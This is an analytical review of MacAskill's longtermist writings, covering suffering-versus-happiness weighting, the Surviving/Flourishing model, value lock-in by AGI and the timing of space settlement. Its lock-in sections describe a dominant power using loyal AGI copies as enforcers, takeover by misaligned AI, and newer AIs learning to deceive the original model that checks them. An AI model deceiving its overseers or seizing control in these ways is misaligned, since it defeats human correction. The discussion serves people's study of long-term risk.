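The test also assumes that enough happiness can make up for any amount of suffering. Some people dispute this, including Anthony DiGiovanni, who wrote a 2021 critique of the claim that reducing extinction risk has positive expected value. A person can accept that happy lives are good, and so reject the Asymmetry, but still deny that they make up for torture. If one in a billion lives in a future of 10³⁰ were a life of unrelenting agony, there would be 10²¹ such lives. The Total View implies that enough lives barely worth living could outweigh them all.

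Defenders of the view that happiness can outweigh severe suffering note that people drive for pleasure although a crash could leave them in terrible pain, so they seem to give severe suffering a finite weight. Critics answer that someone in agony after a crash may reject the trade-off they accepted earlier, and that accepting a risk for oneself is different from imposing it on others. The driving example is decent evidence about trade-offs within one life, but much weaker evidence that one person's joy can compensate for another's torment.

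In 2025 MacAskill estimated that, under moral uncertainty, suffering should get about four to ten times as much weight as happiness. Even at ten times, a future with twenty units of happiness for each unit of suffering is good. But whether a future is good also depends on how one combines moral theories. In an example from *No Easy Eutopia*, the second essay of the series, MacAskill and Moorhouse divide their confidence equally among three utilitarian theories. The first has no limits on value, the second limits both good and bad, and the third limits only the good. On the third, the best feasible future is worth 1, extinction 0 and the worst future −10,000.

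MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a cautious option with an ambitious one. The cautious option gives a 90% chance of a pleasant but limited utopia and a 5% chance each of eutopia and extinction. The ambitious option gives a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If dystopia means the worst future, averaging the three theories gives the cautious option a value of about 0.53 and the ambitious one about −333, almost entirely because of the third theory. Another way of putting the theories on a common scale makes the ambitious option look far better. They draw no strong conclusion about which method is right, so a reader who accepts all their probabilities could still prefer either option.

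### How far the future falls short of the best

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill focuses mostly on how far the future will fall short of the best one humanity could feasibly reach, rather than on whether its overall value will be positive. He multiplies two quantities. *Surviving* is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, such as from extinction or a takeover by misaligned AI. *Flourishing* is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids such a loss, as a share of the value of the best feasible future.

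If Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%, which is close to MacAskill's own view, the future is 8% as valuable as the best possible future. Removing all risk to survival would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Perfecting the futures in which humanity survives would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk. MacAskill still gives the two kinds of work roughly equal priority, because he doesn't know how much anyone can raise Flourishing.

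MacAskill was more pessimistic in 2022, when he put Flourishing below 1%. He later moved close to 10%, and then settled on 5–10%.

*No Easy Eutopia* explains why the figure is so low. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, with no war and very little animal suffering. On the Total View, it would achieve almost none of the value that was possible. If there are 20 billion galaxies to settle, even an ideal civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one twenty-billionth of it. A society could also go wrong in ways its members wouldn't notice, for example by owning digital minds or misunderstanding what makes a life go well.

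They model the value of the future as a product of many factors. Ten factors of 0.9 each multiply to about 0.35. If five factors independently take random values between 0 and 1, their expected average is 0.5, but their expected product is 1/32, or about 0.03. If the five always had the same value, the expected product would be 1/6, about five times as high. A society that thinks carefully about animals will probably think more carefully about digital minds too, so the expected product is likely to be somewhere between these two figures.

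A critical reply, *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, objects that a model multiplying factors between 0 and 1 can never give a future a negative value. This is a serious gap, since cruelty to digital minds could make a future worse than extinction. Allowing negative factors wouldn't fix it, because the product of two negative numbers is positive, so a future with two moral disasters could be rated as good. The model is therefore useful for illustrating how a good future falls short, but can't be used to estimate the chance of a bad one.

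Capping how good a future can be might avoid the pessimism, since common-sense utopia could then come close to the cap. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that such a theory can become extremely sensitive to small amounts of suffering. Suppose good and bad are each capped at 1, and that one star system of happy people gets halfway to the cap on good, while one of misery gets halfway to the cap on bad. A civilisation spread across 10²² stars, with misery around just one of them, then scores at most 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. That misery matters less if the theory subtracts bad from good before applying the cap, but a tiny change in the balance can then turn a future no better than extinction into eutopia.

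Without a cap, the best future would probably be whatever arrangement produces the most value from given resources, repeated across every galaxy. To avoid this, MacAskill now proposes a theory, in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), on which, roughly, additional lives of the same kind add less and less value. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents*, a critical response, argues that if the theory caps suffering in the same way, a billion tortured lives could count for as much as a trillion, and if it doesn't, tiny chances of immense suffering dominate every decision. Leaving suffering uncapped would also make it harder for a vast future to be good overall, because the value of its happiness would level off while the harm of its suffering kept adding up.

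### Moral convergence and trade

Even if few possible futures are very good, people are more likely to reach one if they aim for it. *Convergence and Compromise* therefore considers whether future people would come to agree on what is good and want to bring it about. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is unlikely. People agree today on the value of health and wealth partly because these help with almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of both, someone who values bliss and someone who values achievement will want very different worlds. Objective moral truths, if they exist, may seem so strange that people ignore them, and if they don't exist, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with the same ones.

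Wealth does not reliably make people altruistic either. Billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This also weakens MacAskill's hope that richer people will do more good on purpose.

Forethought's essay presents partial agreement combined with trade as more promising. If most people wanted common-sense utopia and a minority accepted the Total View, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. This works because the groups want different galaxies. They would have much less to offer each other if each wanted every galaxy for a different purpose. Trade also requires that people with good values have some power, which they may not if a few people control everything.

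*Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* calls this combination of conditions very specific and perhaps unlikely. That seems a little harsh, since MacAskill and Moorhouse count even one person in a million, weighted by power, as a meaningful minority. Threats are a bigger problem, because someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless people who do care hand over resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't looked deeply into this, but they accept that such threats, if carried out, could make the future worse than extinction.

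If Flourishing is negative, a better chance of survival lowers the expected value of the future. With Flourishing at −5%, for example, raising Surviving from 80% to 100% would lower the expected value from −4% to −5%, and settling more galaxies could multiply the loss.

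## Value lock-in by AI and the timing of space settlement

Settling more galaxies could do more good or more harm, depending largely on what the settlers value. MacAskill thinks one set of values could become dominant within the next few centuries and last as long as civilisation does. Because of this possibility, called value lock-in, he would delay the start of space settlement, though he wants humanity to settle space eventually.

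### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill compares events by the significance, persistence and contingency of the states of affairs they bring about. Significance is how much value a state adds per unit of time, persistence is how long it lasts, and contingency is how far it depends on the event. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) define these terms exactly in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*. If the state lasts for time *T* when the event happens, and the event changes the state's duration by Δ*T* and its total value by Δ*V*, then significance is Δ*V*/Δ*T*, persistence is *T*, and contingency is Δ*T*/*T*. Their product is Δ*V*.

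In their example, a state would add 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value in four successive periods. Without the event, it would exist only in the second and third periods. With the event, it exists in all four. Persistence is 4, and contingency is 1/2. Significance is the average value of the two extra periods, which is (1 + 8)/2 = 9/2. The product is 4 × 1/2 × 9/2 = 9.

Bringing about a long-lasting state doesn't make an event important if the state would have come about anyway. Plant makes the generous guess that the early abolitionists ended slavery 300 years sooner than it otherwise would have ended. If slavery then stays abolished for a million years, the persistence of abolition is a million years, but its contingency is only 0.0003, and multiplying the two gives 300 years.

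The main historical example in chapter 4 is the rise of Confucianism. In China's Warring States period, which ended in 221 BC, Confucians competed with Mohists, Daoists and the thinkers later called Legalists. The Qin dynasty, which favoured Legalist ideas, burned books and executed scholars. The early Han court mixed Legalist policies with a watered-down Daoism. According to a history from the first century BC, one Confucian had to fight a boar in a pigpen because he told the empress dowager that a Daoist classic was the words of a menial servant.

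In the endnotes to What We Owe the Future, MacAskill follows the historian Liang Cai, who rejects the usual view that Confucianism became state doctrine under Emperor Wu. Wu employed six Confucian officials in half a century, while twelve reached leading positions in the 25 years of Emperor Xuan's rule. Cai argues that a witchcraft scandal at the end of Wu's reign disrupted the old elite and gave Confucians the chance to rise. If she is right, an accident of court politics helped decide China's official philosophy for most of the next two thousand years.

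Plant says that no historical example in the book convincingly passes all three tests, though he examines only abolition. Confucianism does better than abolition on contingency, since a rival school could plausibly have won. But it lost its official position in the twentieth century, after about two thousand years, which is 0.2% of a million. MacAskill also cut some claims about the long-term harms of slavery from an earlier draft. They came from persistence studies, which traces present-day differences to events centuries ago, and a review he commissioned left him too unsure of the field's findings. The historical evidence therefore supports influence lasting centuries or perhaps a few millennia. MacAskill's case for longer influence depends on something past rulers lacked, which he thinks AGI could provide.

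### How AGI could fix values in place

Software can outlast any machine that runs it, because people can copy it exactly. For example, people can still play Atari's 1977 version of Pong, which, unlike the 1972 arcade machine, was software. An AGI's goals could survive in the same way, with backups in case of damage. People could train an AGI to share their goals, write the goals in directly, or perhaps upload their own minds.

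AGI could also give its owners unmatched power. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect that AI capable of doing research will compress a century of technological progress into a few years. They use a toy model to show how a small lead could grow. Under ordinary exponential growth, where an economy's size is *e*^*t*, a country one period ahead of its rival stays about 2.7 times as large. If growth accelerates, so that size is *e*^(*t*²), the leader is *e*^(2*t*+1) times as large, which is about 20 times at *t* = 1 and 150 times at *t* = 2. The model assumes that the rival can't catch up by copying the leader's technology.

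Dictators today depend on soldiers and officials who might desert them. As *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explains, an automated army and bureaucracy could be totally loyal, and a regime could keep replacing its AI workforce with copies of the same loyal model. The dominant power might be a state, a company or an AI with goals nobody intended. Once it has no serious rivals, nobody with competing values is strong enough to act on them. Rule by AI need not mean lock-in, though. In an endnote, MacAskill imagines a society of AIs that keep reasoning about morality and changing their minds, and says he has no idea whether to expect it to be better or worse than a world tied to human values.

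Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make stronger claims in *AGI and Lock-In*, a companion report on the supplementary page for *What We Owe the Future*. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to perfectly preserve detailed specifications of a wide variety of values, and that people could build institutions that would very probably pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

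MacAskill restates their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A dominant power that wants its constitution to last indefinitely could train an AGI to understand and enforce it, give that AGI control over military and police robots, and store copies of the AGI in many places. As the working AIs learn and change, the power could reload the original AGI to check that they still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant.

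Storing the values is relatively easy. Suppose the institution keeps ten copies, each with an independent 1% chance of loss in any year, and replaces lost copies annually. The chance of losing all ten in one year is 10⁻²⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴ over a million years. But every copy would share any flaw in the original. The conclusion also rests on three harder assumptions: that developers can give an AGI exactly the values they choose, that it will apply them sensibly in circumstances its developers did not foresee, and that nobody inside or outside the institution can overthrow it. There is no agreed solution yet to the first problem. Even if all three assumptions hold, the argument shows that someone could lock in their values but doesn't establish how likely anyone is to try.

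The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would ensure stable values or lead to a world takeover. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review on his blog Overcoming Bias, he points out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely and still change their values. Software also changes, and it degrades over time. Bacteria, which biologists until recently considered immortal, compete fiercely, but none of them rules the world.

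Hanson's objection holds for immortality alone. But a firm has no perfect copy of its founder to inspect each new manager, and *AGI and Lock-In* relies heavily on that kind of check. The check might fail if the newer AIs became much more capable than the original and learned to deceive it.

Hanson thinks the only scenario in the book that could produce lasting world domination is Nick Bostrom's, in which a single AI quickly becomes more capable than all of humanity. He considers that unlikely. Accelerating growth offers another route, but only if the leader's rivals fail to catch up. Hanson also expects any ruler of Earth to face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. That may rule out permanent lock-in, but a billion years of bad values would still be bad enough to support MacAskill's argument.

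### The case for waiting

In the book, MacAskill lists the first serious efforts to settle space, along with AGI and a world government, among the events that humanity has reason to delay. A world government would end the competition between states that has often changed values. Settlement would carry the founders' values to places where nobody could easily correct them. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* he adds that star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, so their first owners could keep them indefinitely. If ownership went to whoever arrived first, the groups most powerful at the start would stay powerful, while an auction would favour whoever was richest at the time.

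MacAskill would use the delay for a long reflection, a safe and stable period in which humanity works out what is good before it takes irreversible steps. He thinks it could be worth spending many centuries on this. He also wants political experiments, free speech and international norms that stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law restrains companies.

These measures lead to what MacAskill calls the lock-in paradox. If society permits everything, the most aggressive ideology may suppress the rest, so people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in. Ord suggests that humanity might permanently commit itself to avoiding extinction and other terrible outcomes, but to little else for now.

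Figures in Ord's paper *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) suggest that even a long delay in settling space would lose only a tiny fraction of the galaxies within reach. The affectable universe has a radius of about 16.5 billion light years. Because space is expanding, each year of delay shortens the distance a probe can reach by about one light year, measured in today's distances. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so each year of delay loses a fraction of 3/(16.5 × 10⁹), or about one part in 5.5 billion. With 20 billion galaxies in reach, that is between three and four galaxies a year. A thousand-year delay would lose about 3,600 galaxies, or one in every 5.5 million.

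If a thousand years of reflection made the eventual civilisation 1% better, the gain would be about 55,000 times the loss from the delay. MacAskill can therefore argue for both settling space and waiting to do so without contradicting himself.

The risk of extinction during the wait matters much more than the lost galaxies. Ord's estimate for natural hazards, 0.01% per century, adds up to a 0.1% chance of extinction over a thousand years, an expected loss about 5,500 times as large as that from the galaxies. At 1% per century, the chance of extinction is nearly 10%. This risk counts against waiting only to the extent that earlier settlement would have removed it, but its size shows why MacAskill insists that the long reflection must be safe.

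Institute for the Future's *Book Review* supports the advice to wait, because today's institutions are too weak for a civilisation on several planets. Hanson worries that a body strong enough to stop every state and company from racing ahead could also impose its own values, a danger he says MacAskill doesn't consider. He expects values to converge faster under such a body than under open competition, and he doubts that deliberation has done much to change values so far. His worry about enforcement is a strong objection, because according to the lock-in paradox some rules must become permanent, but the paradox doesn't explain how to stop the people who enforce those rules from adding more.

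The possibility of war between settled worlds is another reason to make decisions before anyone leaves. In Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), Oscar Delaney and Mia Taylor worry that a rogue star system could create suffering on an enormous scale or trigger a catastrophe that spreads across the galaxy. Other systems would be too far away to punish it afterwards. They propose that every probe leaving the Solar System carry a superintelligent AI powerful enough to enforce a narrow universal code. Forethought's *Our research*, which summarises the proposal, lists lock-in itself among its main drawbacks, along with pervasive surveillance and the chance that identical AIs would all fail in the same way.

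### How the timetable has changed since 2022

In 2022, MacAskill gave AGI roughly a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2050. His main source was Ajeya Cotra's model, which compares the computing power needed to train AI with benchmarks from biology, such as the human brain and evolution. Her best guess was 12–17% by 2036, but the year in which the chance reached 50% ranged from 2040 on aggressive assumptions to 2090 on conservative ones. Tom Davidson's central estimate was 8% by 2036.

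Forecasters have since come to expect AGI much sooner. In 2025 the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 77% chance that AGI, on one definition, would arrive by 2045, a figure MacAskill cites in *Persistent Path-Dependence*. By late 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%. Legg's term may be less demanding than the book's definition, so the forecasts aren't strictly comparable. But if he is even roughly right, there won't be time for centuries of reflection before AGI. People would have to reflect after it arrives, while trying to postpone other irreversible decisions.

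Settlement might be one of the first of those decisions. Forethought's 2025 essay estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy beyond it. Each spacecraft could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill guesses that widespread settlement may follow only a few years after people realise it is coming.

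He therefore suggests acting on space law now. New treaties or domestic laws could make travel beyond the Solar System conditional on international agreement, or allow it only for science. Limits on taking resources could start once the space economy reaches 1% of Earth's. Resources within the Solar System matter too, because solar farms in space could give one country a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth, and let it outgrow everyone else without fighting. Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse have since examined that danger in a piece that Forethought summarises. They estimate about an 85% chance that growth in space gives the first mover a large but recoverable lead, and about a 5% chance that it gives a decisive advantage. Those estimates make the danger less likely than the billionfold figure suggests, but 5% is still high for an outcome that might be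 permanent.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* objects that signing a treaty now could be a mistake if superintelligent AI would later help people write a better one. MacAskill's proposal for explicitly temporary commitments partly addresses this objection. Major new laws and institutions would lapse after, say, 20 years unless people renewed them. Thomas Jefferson similarly thought every constitution should expire after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements, which helped to bring countries other than the United States on board.

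An expiry date may not answer Hanson, even though a body that supervised the waiting would be due to lose its powers on schedule. MacAskill's own idea of "lock-in escape velocity" shows how the body could keep them. Leaders who are secure for ten years can use that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. A 20-year mandate may be long enough to start this process. Seventeen such terms, beginning with the first ten years, would last 1.3 million years in total. The chance of completing all seventeen would be about 17% if each attempt had a 90% chance of success, and about 84% if each had a 99% chance.

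Plant's complaint that people always think their own time is special applies even more strongly to the new timetable. Plant notes that MacAskill himself, in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, argued against the view that ours is a pivotal period. In 2025 MacAskill estimated that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. That would leave most of the uncertainty for later generations to resolve, but a third is still a very large share for one century out of thousands or millions, and the evidence for it is almost entirely an argument about what AGI will make possible.

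MacAskill also now doubts that extinction would leave our part of the universe empty. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilisation. Even if all life on Earth ended, he sees about a 50% chance that aliens would settle the region. If those civilisations would be as good as ours on average, preventing human extinction might be worth 75% less than it first appears. The value of settling space then depends more on how much better or worse human settlers would be than whoever might replace them.

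MacAskill concedes that the world probably won't choose to delay the race for space resources. He expects that, by default, whichever country or company takes the resources first will keep them. He would rather people agreed on a fairer way to divide them, but he has no settled view on whether every person should get an equal share, what to reserve for future generations or digital minds, or how many star systems to leave untouched.

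MacAskill has also broadened the long reflection into "viatopia", his term for a society on track for a near-best future without yet knowing what that future is. In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he warned that locking in today's best guesses could make errors permanent before anyone noticed them. But in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he also lists as a condition enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the society's structures, so he still has to decide which of today's guesses to protect.
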